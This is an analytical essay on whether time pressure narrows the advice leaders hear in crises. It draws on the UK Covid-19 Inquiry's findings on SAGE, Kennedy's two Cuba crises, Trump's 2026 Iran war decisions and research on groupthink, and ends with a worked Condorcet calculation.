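The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that the government first tried to slow the spread of the virus. By 13 March, it was clear that there were several times more cases than the government had thought and that this approach could overwhelm the health service. Ministers advised people to limit contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown a week later. The Inquiry thinks they should have ordered it a week earlier, and cites modelling which suggests that doing so would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

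Scientists share some of the responsibility. The Institute for Government, a think tank, reads the Inquiry as finding that Vallance and other scientists were wrong to advise against early lockdowns. According to the BBC, the Inquiry found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon it. The Office of the Chief Medical Officer (2024) replied to criticism of the early advice by pointing out that SAGE had advised the government on 5 March to plan for social and behavioural measures. It also denied that Whitty and Vallance had differed significantly over when to lock down. If so, the two people who brought SAGE's advice to ministers largely agreed on the most important question, and a minister who doubted one would have learned little by asking the other.

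Ministers helped narrow the advice by leaving their aims unclear. John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller, told the Inquiry that the modelling group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail because he did not know whether ministers would accept such radical measures. The scientists spent less time on options they guessed ministers would reject. Hallett says ministers should have stated their objectives and any measures they had ruled out.

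*Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022), an article addressed to the Inquiry, argues that government policy at critical times failed to take adequate account of scientific evidence. This criticism fits autumn 2020 better than early March. By the autumn, ministers were imposing weak restrictions despite SAGE's warnings, whereas in early March the scientists themselves were cautious about a lockdown.

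Neither side had good data. Testing capacity was limited and surveillance was poor, so officials did not know how far the virus had spread. Another economist or virologist would not have increased testing capacity, but someone with field experience in public health might have asked sooner whether the low case numbers were reliable. Hallett similarly suggests that experts from more varied backgrounds might have challenged orthodox thinking, but she does not claim that this would have led to an earlier lockdown.

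Ministers' public language made the range of opinion look narrower than it was. They used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. Vallance later said ministers sometimes wanted to hide behind the science. According to PreventionWeb, a site about disaster risk, governments in emergencies tend to defer to an expert agency's consensus, partly to deflect responsibility, though outside experts may not share that consensus.

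### Did advice widen as the weeks passed?

The circle of scientists advising the UK government grew. SAGE met ten times in March 2020, according to the Institute for Government's *UK government coronavirus decision making*. It also set up sub-groups on subjects such as the environment, ethnicity and social care. More than 350 scientists had contributed to its work by February 2022, but that figure covers two years, so it does not show how fast the circle grew in the first two months.

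The route to ministers became less clear over the same period. In mid-March, the government set up new ministerial groups, and Vallance said it was uncertain until May how scientific advice reached them, although SAGE's conclusions still went to meetings in Downing Street. A taskforce in the Cabinet Office then took over much of the work of supporting decisions. According to the Institute for Government, the Inquiry criticised this taskforce for lacking diverse thinking and being closed to outside voices. The taskforce's head began attending SAGE meetings only in December. So more scientists were contributing advice, but the officials closest to ministers remained a fairly closed group.

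Johnson did look for people who disagreed. On 20 September 2020, he held what his office called a "challenge" meeting with dissenting scientists and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. One participant, Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, had been invited to Cabinet Office discussions as early as April. Heneghan kept talking to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November.

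Some dissenters describe a very different experience. *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, published in Trust the Evidence, a newsletter associated with Heneghan, accuses the establishment of refusing to consider alternative views from outsiders and censoring those who expressed them. Heneghan's access to Downing Street is hard to reconcile with complete exclusion, but critics may still have been unwelcome in public debate, and the meeting with Johnson came six months after the decision to lock down. On the official side, many SAGE members also received abuse after their names became public, and Neil Ferguson, a modeller at Imperial College London, said that critics portrayed modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

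It is also unclear whether hearing the dissenters led to a better decision. The Inquiry found that the government's restrictions in England that autumn were too weak, and that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the November lockdown. A briefing paper for the chancellor had advised him to "push back strongly" against a short lockdown, but did not analyse the economic cost of going without one. The dissenters may have had some influence on Johnson, but other people were also arguing against restrictions.

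### One virus, four governments

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran their own health policies, so their responses can be compared with the UK government's response to the same virus at much the same time. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Cabinet was often sidelined and a small group of ministers held authority in Scotland, but the full Welsh Cabinet took part and mostly decided by consensus. The urgency was similar, so a shortage of time cannot explain the difference between the Welsh and UK governments. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller governments left much of the early response to the UK government and had fewer decisions to coordinate.

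Scientific advice in Wales also broadened as the emergency grew more urgent, the opposite of what time pressure should produce. Advice from Public Health Wales, the national health protection body, normally reached ministers only through the Chief Medical Officer. The Welsh Government did not consult the body adequately in January and February. Requests for its advice began to rise in mid-February and surged in early March. Mark Drakeford, the first minister, could not rule out that hearing its views more directly would have changed his government's actions.

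Wales's problems with representation at SAGE began before the pandemic. The organisers invited the Chief Scientific Adviser for Wales, who did not attend because health was outside his remit. His colleague Rob Orford, who advised on health, had questioned this arrangement in August 2019, but he did not attend until 11 February 2020, and then only as an observer.

Northern Ireland depended on even fewer people. Ian Young, the health department's chief scientific adviser, was ill from 12 February to 23 March, and Northern Ireland had no local group to interpret SAGE's work until he set one up on 27 April. Hallett concludes that very few people, if any, could challenge the advice ministers received. But she found no evidence that Northern Ireland's politicians had asked for SAGE's papers.

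Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, could not question SAGE's members directly and thought their advice was not tailored enough to Scotland, so she had her Chief Medical Officer set up a separate group. The group could advise on subjects that ministers had not raised, and did so eight times. But Gregor Smith, who was Chief Medical Officer for most of 2020, attended only 8 of its 40 meetings that year, so having a broader range of scientists did not guarantee that he heard their discussions.

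### Why was the advice narrow?

Time pressure explains some of the narrowness, mainly because the advisers themselves were short of time. Lucy Yardley, who later co-chaired the behavioural group, said there was no time or money to search systematically for members, and that only people who could get away from their jobs and families could contribute much. Most members were unpaid. The government eventually gave universities money to cover the teaching of the busiest members, according to the UK Government's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups*. It could have arranged this funding and searched for members before the emergency.

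Secrecy explains why outside scientists could not examine SAGE's advice, but not why the co-chairs invited the people they did. Johnson met dissenters, which is some evidence that he did not simply prefer agreeable advisers, though his sidelining of the Cabinet suggests he did not always want a wide discussion. There is little evidence about the effect of strain. The scientists worked very long hours under great pressure, but the practice of writing a single consensus came from a recommendation made ten years earlier.

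Arrangements made before 2020 best explain how narrow the advice was. The expert committees, the personal networks and the form of the minutes all predated the pandemic, as did the lack of an economic counterpart to SAGE. It is hard to say whether COVID-19 narrowed the circle, because SAGE had no fixed membership before the crisis. The evidence about who took part comes from the invitations and from what witnesses said about how people got them, and nobody in Hallett's account compares the group of early 2020 with the SAGEs of previous emergencies.

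The Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, covered the years of preparation. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry* reports that the Inquiry concluded groupthink among civil servants, experts and ministers had probably been a "systemic flaw". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, ministers received too narrow a range of scientific advice and often failed to challenge it, while advisers lacked the freedom to express different opinions.

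Hallett's second report is more favourable to the scientists, finding that SAGE gave high-quality advice and needs no fundamental change. Both reports can be right, because a group can answer its questions well even when years of narrow planning have limited the questions people ask. Some scientists accept the first report's finding of groupthink. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the microbiologist Simon Clarke called it a sign of wider problems in Britain's scientific establishment. Another scientist wrote separately that researchers challenge one another all the time and that government planning needs something like peer review.

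### Outside challenge, and what the government has agreed to

The Inquiry recommended red teams, groups whose job is to find weaknesses in a plan. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning*, they would consist of experts from outside government in science, economics and social subjects, and would regularly test the evidence and advice behind emergency plans. Trust the Evidence, which had long argued for red teams, mocked the proposal for being unclear about whether they would sit inside or outside the civil service. This matters because officials who depend on the department for promotion have a reason to go easy on its plan.

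The second report recommended a register of experts, refreshed through open calls for applications, and prompt publication of technical advice, including economic advice. These measures would help most before an emergency, when organisers have time to find people they don't know. Hallett was concerned to learn that modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts were again working somewhat separately during the mpox outbreak of 2022, two years after COVID-19 exposed the problem.

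In its March 2026 response, the UK Government (2026) said it already keeps a register of experts for SAGE and would improve how it selects them during the year. It called open applications a "longer-term ambition" because a call could bring in more applicants than officials can assess, and the register must stay small enough to use in a crisis. It also promised to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but left the government of the day to decide when publishing advice would do more harm than good.

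## Why do some leaders consult fewer people in a crisis and others more?

Boris Johnson inherited most of the arrangements that brought him scientific advice, whereas American presidents can largely build their own, so theirs reflect their preferences more closely. Political scientists call these arrangements an advisory system, meaning the way a leader decides who gives advice, in what form and how freely they can disagree.

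### Ways of arranging advice

Richard Tanner Johnson sorted advisory systems into three kinds in a 1974 book on how presidents manage the White House, and Alexander George developed the classification in 1980. Neither based it on deadlines, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each system works.

| System | How advice reaches the president | Usual example | Likely effect of a short deadline |
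|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Departments send proposals up through fixed channels, and staff turn them into options | Eisenhower | Officials skip steps, and the president hears only the people at the top of each channel |
| Competitive | Rivals with overlapping jobs bring their quarrels to the president | Franklin Roosevelt | The president has no time to hear every rival, so whoever gets in first has an advantage |
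| Collegial | A small team argues the problem through with the president | Kennedy | The team can meet at once, but it may not look outside itself |

US presidents have used the National Security Council (NSC) in different ways. According to The Irish Times (2026), Truman created it to weigh options formally and coordinate the departments, while Nixon and Carter used it to generate ideas. Obama's NSC staff complained of "death by Situation Room meeting".

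George thought an advisory system had to suit the president's temperament, including his tolerance for conflict among advisers. When time is short, a president who dislikes quarrels would probably cut debate first, because the deadline is a respectable reason to do so.

In his 2001 book on presidents and their inner circles, Thomas Preston attributes differences in how presidents consult mainly to temperament. Presidents who need a lot of control keep decisions in a small group they dominate. Those with experience in the policy area rely more on their own judgment, and those who tolerate complexity look for more information and more conflicting views.

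On this account, a deadline affects some leaders much more than others. If there is time to hear only eight advisers, a president who wants to hear five can still hear them all, but one who wants to hear twenty must leave out twelve. Lack of time should therefore narrow counsel most for leaders who normally consult widely, while leaders who need control will have a small circle with or without a deadline.

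David Mitchell's 2005 article on centralised advisory systems adds another factor, the president's control over the advisory process. Two presidents can have the same formal committees, but one lets them work out options while the other settles the question with a few people and tells the committees afterwards. Short decision time should matter less to the second president, because that president already did not depend on the committees.

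### Kennedy in 1961 and 1962

John F. Kennedy is the standard example of a collegial president, but he took advice very differently in two crises over Cuba eighteen months apart.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had begun training Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro before Kennedy took office. Kennedy held his first full White House meeting on the plan on 28 January 1961. About 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs 79 days later, on 17 April, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

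Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, and Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, argued for the plan to invade Cuba and also judged its chances of success. To keep it secret, they withheld it from the CIA's own analysts and from the State Department officials who dealt with Cuba every day. At a meeting on 4 April, Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy had invited, denounced the plan. Kennedy then asked the others for their opinions, and nobody defended Fulbright's position. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, had written to the president against the invasion but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had told Schlesinger not to push any further, saying the president had made up his mind.

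The planners had eleven weeks, which was long enough to consult a Cuba desk, but they claimed to be short of time. They warned that Castro would soon have Soviet jets, that the rainy season was coming, and that Guatemala wanted the exiles out of its training camps.

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He and his advisers had six days to choose a response in private before he told the public on 22 October. He gathered a group of about fifteen, later known as the ExComm, and changed how it worked. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, its members spoke as equals and had no chairman. Experts and former officials came in to argue particular points. The group divided into teams that wrote up the cases for a blockade and for an air strike, then swapped papers and criticised each other's. Irving Janis, who developed the theory of groupthink,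 used the ExComm as his main example of how a cohesive group can avoid it.

Kennedy also stayed away from some of the meetings. Robert Kennedy thought this was wise because even strong-minded people tend to tell a president what they believe he wants to hear. The president was also absent because he kept to his schedule of campaign trips, to Connecticut on 17 October and the Midwest on the 19th, partly so that reporters would not notice anything unusual.

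Kennedy had more time to decide before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 than during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, yet he heard less disagreement in 1961. This suggests that time pressure is not the main cause of narrowing. Secrecy limited how many people he could ask, but it was strict both times, so it doesn't explain the difference either. Nor does his temperament, which had presumably not changed much in the eighteen months between the two crises.

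After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy stopped taking the CIA's assurances on trust, replaced Dulles, and brought his brother and his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, who had played little part in the invasion decision, into foreign policy. It also mattered that nobody had a plan ready in 1962, whereas rejecting the invasion in 1961 meant disbanding an armed force that already existed, with the people who had built it in the room. The risk that a mistake in 1962 would lead to nuclear war should also, on Kruglanski's theory, have kept minds open longer. Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

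The deliberation of 1962 had limits. Kennedy ruled out accepting the missiles almost from the start, so the group argued mainly about how to remove them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, met him as a body only once in those six days. They wanted an air strike but got little hearing. When Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suggested trading American bases for the missiles, others in the group attacked him for it. Yet on 27 October Kennedy agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador of this. Only about nine people knew, and Vice-President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. At the most dangerous point of the crisis, Kennedy made the key concession in a smaller circle than the ExComm, probably again for secrecy.

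President Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings that Robert Kennedy describes in his memoir. The historian Sheldon Stern studied the tapes and found that Robert Kennedy had often argued for tougher action than the memoir suggests.

A wider circle would not have been more cautious either. Kennedy briefed congressional leaders shortly before his speech on 22 October, and several of them, including Fulbright, the lone public dissenter of 1961, pressed for an invasion.

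### Sixteen days in February 2026

Donald Trump discussed going to war with Iran in the White House Situation Room, which Kennedy set up after the Bay of Pigs. The fullest account of those meetings is The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article based on anonymous interviews. The White House declined to comment on it.

On 11 February, Israel's prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, made the case to Trump and seven of his aides for a joint attack. The organisers kept the meeting small to prevent leaks, and other cabinet secretaries did not know about it. The White House called it at such short notice that Vice-President JD Vance could not get back from Azerbaijan in time. Netanyahu argued that bombing, together with an uprising that Israeli intelligence would encourage, could bring down the regime. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

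American intelligence analysts assessed the plan overnight, dividing it into four aims. They judged that the United States could kill Iran's supreme leader and cripple its military, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were unrealistic. The next day John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told Trump that Netanyahu's scenarios for regime change were "farcical", and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, agreed in cruder terms. Trump said that regime change would be "their problem" and remained interested in the first two aims.

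Within a day, Trump had received independent advice that bluntly contradicted an ally. He accepted the criticism but did not give up the attack. Several of his advisers said he had effectively decided weeks before the end of February and only had to settle the date.

The date depended on a deadline. In late February, intelligence showed that Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, would soon meet other senior officials above ground, and Netanyahu urged Trump to move quickly. Trump held the last meeting at about 5pm on 26 February and asked each person there for an opinion.

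Vance, the only one who opposed the war outright, called it a bad idea but said he would support it. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the risks and the drain on munitions but gave no opinion, and neither did Ratcliffe. Rubio advised against a war for regime change but thought the United States could destroy Iran's missile programme. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, who had told colleagues she was worried, said Trump should go ahead if he felt national security required it. The White House counsel said the plan was legal, and when Trump pressed him for a personal view, he said the United States should join in if Israel was going to attack anyway. The two communications officials left the decision to the president. Only Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued for war on its merits.

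Nine advisers spoke in about 90 minutes, or about ten minutes each. The White House had left out the treasury secretary, the energy secretary and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. Hearing those three would have taken another half hour. Caine told Trump that he had until 4pm the next day to give the order, and Trump sent it 22 minutes before the deadline. Lack of time therefore does not explain why the three were left out, though it does explain Vance's absence on 11 February.

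Trump's circle grew as the deadline approached. He had seven aides with him on 11 February and nine on the 26th. The newcomers were Vance, a lawyer and two communications officials, and two envoys who had been negotiating with Iran gave their views by telephone that week. The larger group still included nobody responsible for energy or finance, although Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

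Secrecy explains more. *Two weeks of war*, an account by the CNN reporters Cancryn, Atwood and colleagues, quotes a senior official who said planning was less robust than normal amid efforts to limit the circle and prevent leaks. But according to Ynetnews, summarising a Wall Street Journal report from August 2026, Trump called Gabbard to the Oval Office days before the attack and asked whether a full-scale war was the right move. She warned him that killing Khamenei could produce a harder government and that Iran would probably close the strait. If the report is right, she already knew what Trump was considering, so fear of a leak is a weak reason for leaving her out on the 26th.

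Gabbard would not discuss this when senators questioned her in March (Tucker, Klepper and Groves, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard won't say whether she warned Trump*). However, Joe Kent, a counterterrorism official who resigned over the war, says that he and other senior officials with doubts "were not allowed" to take them to the president (AP, *Ex-counterterrorism official says he wasn't allowed to share concerns about Iran war*). Both accounts may be accurate, since Trump could have asked for Gabbard's opinion while his staff kept others away.

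These accounts deserve some caution because they changed as the war went on. An early one, The Nightly's *All the President's men*, reported that few in the inner circle had opposed the attack and that Vance had urged Trump to "go big and go fast" if he was going to strike at all. The later article explains that Vance gave this advice after he had already lost the main argument. That is plausible, but by April the war was going badly, which gave anonymous officials a reason to remember their doubts more clearly than their silence. Caine's position is the hardest to determine, because The Irish Times' article presents him as persistently spelling out risks, while the Journal's sources recall him and Hegseth assuring Trump several times that they would manage any problems that arose.

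### A council cut before the war

Most of the narrowing happened well before February 2026. The NSC's staff normally collects the departments' views and reconciles them before a decision reaches the president. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) describes how the White House dismantled this system. Julia Curlee was the council's acting senior director for intelligence programs in the first days of Trump's second term, and the White House dismissed her in April 2025. She has a grievance, but she also saw much of the dismantling happen.

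On the third day of Trump's second term, the White House told 160 career officials on loan from other agencies to leave. More dismissals followed in April, after an activist gave Trump a list of supposed enemies in his administration, and again in May. By June 2025, fewer than 50 policy experts remained, compared with a peak of 222 under Obama, about 119 late in Trump's first term and 186 at the end of Joe Biden's term. The Middle East team shrank from ten officers to five just before the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that month. Curlee adds that regular meetings of officials at assistant-secretary level, which would normally work out the consequences of an attack, never resumed.

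Other reports give different totals because they count different people. Ynetnews, summarizing a CNN investigation from June 2026, says the staff fell from about 200 to less than half that. Iran International's *Trump kept diplomats in dark on Iran strikes* (2025) puts the number at under 150 in August 2025. All of them describe a large cut before the war.

The White House rejects the critics' conclusion. Its spokeswoman Anna Kelly told CNN that the council was "more effective and responsive to the President's priorities than ever before", and called it laughable to suggest that departments such as Energy and Treasury had no part in the planning. CNN's sources agreed that people from both departments had attended some sessions but said their forecasts had become marginal. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, told Cancryn and colleagues that Trump didn't need "layers and layers of bureaucrats"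 and that his staff had briefed him on the risks, including the closure of the strait.

Some former officials also defend a small council. Two told CNN that it lets leaders bypass bureaucracy and act faster in a crisis, and another said the lack of bureaucracy had helped Trump produce a plan to end the war in Gaza. Alexander Gray, the NSC's chief of staff in Trump's first term, told NOTUS that the council exists to coordinate and does not need a huge staff to do it. The argument about speed is serious, but Trump had at least sixteen days, and the overnight assessment of Netanyahu's plan shows that the intelligence agencies could already work quickly, so a slow council did not keep him from getting a wider range of advice in February.

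Just Security, a law and policy site, attributes the failure to the president's decision-making rather than to the analysis he received. The journalist John Dickerson makes a similar case, arguing that Trump rejected the process, whereas Kennedy at the Bay of Pigs was one part of an institutional failure. This reading is hard to dispute on the Strait of Hormuz. Caine raised the danger, Gabbard reportedly did too, and the White House insists that Trump knew. The warning reached him despite the cuts to the council, and he discounted it because he expected Iran to give in first.

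On other subjects, the missing staff probably affected what the president heard. An assistant treasury secretary told Senate staff that he knew of no Treasury analysis of energy markets before the attack, according to Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat. If so, the president may have had no Treasury forecast to consider. Curlee argues that when one department plans alone, the president's options shrink without his knowing it, and this could happen even to a president willing to listen.

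The structure was itself largely a matter of preference. Curlee traces the distrust of career officials to the first term, when some became whistleblowers in the Ukraine affair that led to Trump's impeachment. CNN's sources attributed the cuts partly to pressure from Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who claimed that the council employed disloyal people. The cuts fit Preston's description of a president who wants a small group under his own control but, as with Zeira, inferring this wish from the cuts it is supposed to explain would be circular. Trump's other decisions are better evidence because they show the same habit under quite different deadlines. He ordered the June 2025 strikes without telling American diplomats, and Curlee says the raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026 also bypassed the usual process.

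Trump is an extreme case of a common pattern. The historian John Gans told CNN that every president since the Second World War has grown frustrated with the national security bureaucracy over delays or leaks and has narrowed his inner circle. Gans calls the first President Bush's process before the 1991 Gulf War the "gold standard", but even Bush stopped convening formal council meetings as the war went on.

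### Why the doubters gave way

Pantelis Solomou, a behavioural scientist writing in the Cyprus Mail, suggests three reasons why Trump's advisers held back. They had seen him dismiss or push out senior people who resisted him in his first term. They had also seen his gambles succeed, which made them doubt their own judgment. With several doubters in the room, each could leave the decisive objection to someone else.

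Fear of dismissal fits a former official's description to CNN of "fear of bringing bad news to the president". It also fits Vance being the most outspoken opponent, since a president can't dismiss an elected vice-president. But Vance gave way too, so fear of dismissal cannot be the full explanation.

Some of the others held back on principle. Caine repeatedly said his role was only to present options and risks, not to tell the president what to do. Wiles thought it was not her place to challenge a military decision in front of others. A general who holds back for this reason would do so under any president and on any timetable. The drawback is that the listener has to draw the conclusion himself. When Caine warned of one difficulty and then mentioned that the military had plenty of cheap precision bombs, Trump apparently thought the second remark cancelled the first.

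Later events in the war give a rough test of these explanations. At a White House meeting in July, as American bombing appeared to pause, Vance and Caine raised concerns about escalating the war, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026). Trump could dismiss Caine as easily in July as in February, so fear alone does not explain why the general's doubts were more noticeable. But the president's record of success had changed. This fits the prediction by Staw and his co-authors that dissent appears once a group begins to expect failure.

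By the autumn, Trump was questioning the people who had reassured him. Khaama Press' *Trump Seeks Views on Hegseth and Top General Amid Iran War* reports that he asked close allies how Hegseth and Caine were performing, though the White House said he had full confidence in both. In November, Netanyahu was again pressing for strikes and had sent the head of Israeli intelligence to argue for them. This time, according to Gulf News' *Will US strike Iran again?*, the White House asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to assess how Iran might respond to different kinds of attack, including whether it would hit oil and gas facilities in the Gulf. Trump put off the decision until 2027, telling Reuters, "We've got time." He had also had time in February, but the optimists had not yet been proved wrong.

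## Does a smaller circle lead to worse decisions?

People investigate the meetings behind a failure more eagerly than those behind a success, so the best-known examples of narrow counsel are mostly disasters. Trump left his treasury and energy secretaries out of the last meeting before the war with Iran, and the war went badly, but that doesn't by itself show that the small circle was to blame. If the raid on bin Laden's compound had failed, critics might well have blamed the secrecy of Obama's planning.

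### Groupthink and the choice of cases

Janis's theory of groupthink is the most famous attempt to link how a group deliberates to the quality of its decisions. According to *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, 1992), a close-knit group is most likely to put agreement first when it has no contact with outside experts, its leader pushes a favourite option, and its members are under great stress and see little hope of finding a better one. Members then keep their doubts to themselves and press dissenters to conform, and some appoint themselves "mindguards" to protect the group from unwelcome information.

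Janis drew the theory mainly from fiascos, including the appeasement of Nazi Germany, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with two successes, the Cuban missile crisis and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Western Europe. The main criticism is that he chose his cases by how they turned out. Suppose two cabinets each approve a risky rescue without listening to their critics, and only one rescue succeeds, because the weather holds. A researcher who collects fiascos will study only the cabinet that failed and blame groupthink, although the other cabinet deliberated in the same way.

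Experiments avoid this problem but have given the theory little support. Turner and colleagues reviewed six that tried to create groupthink, and none lowered the quality of decisions. In one, from 1977, groups whose leaders were trained to be directive proposed fewer solutions and shared less information, but it made no difference whether the members were friends or strangers. In another, students who had worked together for 15 weeks shared more information than strangers did, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

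Turner and colleagues did produce poor decisions in their own experiments, by combining group cohesion with a threat to members' self-esteem. Groups that also had an excuse for doing badly made significantly better decisions. The researchers conclude that groupthink is a collective effort to protect the group's image. If so, ministers who fear blame have a motive for groupthink even when they have plenty of time. But none of these experiments varied the number of advisers.

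### Coding real crises

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, checked American presidents' handling of 19 crises after the Second World War for seven symptoms of defective decision making. Janis's list of such symptoms includes considering too few options, ignoring the risks of the preferred one, searching poorly for information and making no contingency plans. Herek and colleagues found that defective decisions tended to do more harm to American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict.

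The symptoms concern how thoroughly a group works, regardless of its size. A president who examines the options carefully with four advisers would score better than one who ignores twenty.

*Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (Welch, 1989) re-examined the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises. Welch argued that new evidence made the study's sources look incomplete, and he questioned its conclusions and its criteria for a good process. One mistaken case would not overturn a pattern across 19, but if the sources were misleading even for this crisis, they may be worse for the others.

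Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, measured process and outcome separately. They used published case studies to code the decision process in 31 cases between 1975 and 1993, and surveyed 21 foreign policy experts, who rated how each decision had affected national interests and the level of international conflict. This separation helps limit hindsight bias but does not remove it, since the writers of the case studies presumably knew how each crisis had ended and may have looked harder for ignored warnings when it ended badly.

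The group's structure and its handling of information were both significantly related to the outcomes. Stress and time constraints mattered very little, either to the outcomes or to how well the group handled information. This is evidence against the idea that a deadline by itself ruins deliberation, although a deadline might still reduce the number of people taking part. Schafer and Crichlow extended the work to 39 cases across nine administrations in their 2010 book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, and again concluded that the process affects the outcome.

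In their earlier study, *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) linked faulty decision making to closed-mindedness, an inflated view of the group, pressure to agree, and the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership or methodical procedure. Whether the members had similar backgrounds made no difference, although Janis had expected it to matter.

In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues (2022, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*) also found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour conflict, such as taking risks to avoid a loss. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. If nearly everybody shares a bias, adding different people will not remove it. But the experiments did not test whether a wider group supplies missing knowledge. A treasury official, for example, may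 know things about oil prices that no general does.

### Officials who can check one another

In *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis*, Jost compares governments around the world from 1946 to 2015 and finds that those that bring officials into the leader's decisions tend to perform better in international crises than those that keep them out. According to his later article, he measures performance by whether leaders achieve their goals in the crises they start.

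Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, reviews his book, which covers 152 countries. Jost calls a government's institutions "integrated" if diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officials deliberate with the leader and can see one another's information. In "siloed" institutions, each department reports to the leader but cannot check the others. "Fragmented" institutions exclude officials from the leader's decisions altogether. (He also describes a "dictatorial" type, which is rare.)

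Integrated institutions did better than the others. The siloed type is the most useful for judging whether the size of the circle matters, because a leader can hear from as many departments as before and still miscalculate. Mastro explains that Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif had no institutions through which he could properly test the army's advice when he approved a military operation at Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999.

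In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*, Jost examines two crises under Mao Zedong, the 1962 scare over a Nationalist invasion and the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. Mao allowed broad deliberation in 1962. By 1969, according to Mastro, he had cut himself off from officials whose loyalty he doubted, and he misjudged the conflict. Mao's personality can't easily explain the difference, since he led China in both crises. But the opponent's strength might, because the Soviet Union was far more powerful than the Nationalists on Taiwan.

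Mastro doubts that better institutions are enough. Officials often lack complete information too, and leaders may still interpret accurate reports to fit what they already believe. She adds that it is unclear which bureaucracies can gather information fastest, or how much information is enough, and a leader in a hurry needs to know both. Jost's data also describe a government's standing arrangements, so they provide little evidence about a leader who normally consults widely but stops when a crisis begins.

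### Hard crises could cause both

These studies share a weakness. A hard crisis could produce both poor deliberation and a poor outcome, even if the deliberation did not affect the outcome.

Suppose there are 100 crises, half easy and half hard. Governments succeed in 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, regardless of how well they deliberate. They deliberate well in 40 of the easy crises but in only 10 of the hard ones. The 50 well-deliberated crises will then include 35 successes (32 easy and 3 hard), or 70%. The 50 badly deliberated ones will include 20 successes (8 easy and 12 hard), or 40%. A researcher who could not tell hard crises from easy ones would find a gap of 30 percentage points and might wrongly credit it to good deliberation.

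Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring how hard each crisis was. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) covers every American case in a standard database of international crises. It finds that the structure of the president's advisory system helped to shape how severe American violence was, even after allowing for the setting of the conflict and the balance of power. This is some evidence that advice has an effect of its own. But severe violence is not the same as a bad decision, and a crisis can be hard in other ways, for instance because every option is bad or nobody knows what the opponent wants.

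Schafer and Crichlow found that stress and time constraints didn't make much difference, which also weakens the objection a little, since both are obvious ways a crisis can be hard. Hermann and Dayton likewise found groupthink most often in crises that policymakers had anticipated and had time to handle.

The leader could also be the common cause of a small circle and poor results. Jost argues that leaders exclude well-informed officials when they fear those officials could harm them politically. A leader who feels insecure at home might also pick fights abroad that are hard to win. Alliances could be another common cause. Mastro notes that America's allies are more likely to have integrated institutions, and American backing may help them get what they want in a crisis.

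Researchers cannot settle this question by randomly assigning presidents large or small circles of advisers. There is reasonable evidence that careless deliberation leads to worse decisions, but much less evidence that a small circle does.

### How many advisers are worth the delay?

A calculation based on an argument by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, shows what extra advisers could add in principle. Suppose a leader faces a yes-or-no question and follows the majority of the advisers, each of whom is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

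With three advisers, the chance that all of them are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. The chance that exactly two are right is 44.1%, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong, and each of those cases has a 14.7% chance. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

Waiting for advice lowers the chance of a good result, so in the table we subtract either 2 or 5 percentage points for every adviser after the first. In the last column, we subtract nothing for delay but assume that the advisers share most of their errors.

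| Advisers | Majority right | After charging 2 points each | After charging 5 points each | Majority right, errors mostly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.4 | 68.4 | 71.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 75.7 | 63.7 | 72.7% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 75.4 | 57.4 | 73.5% |

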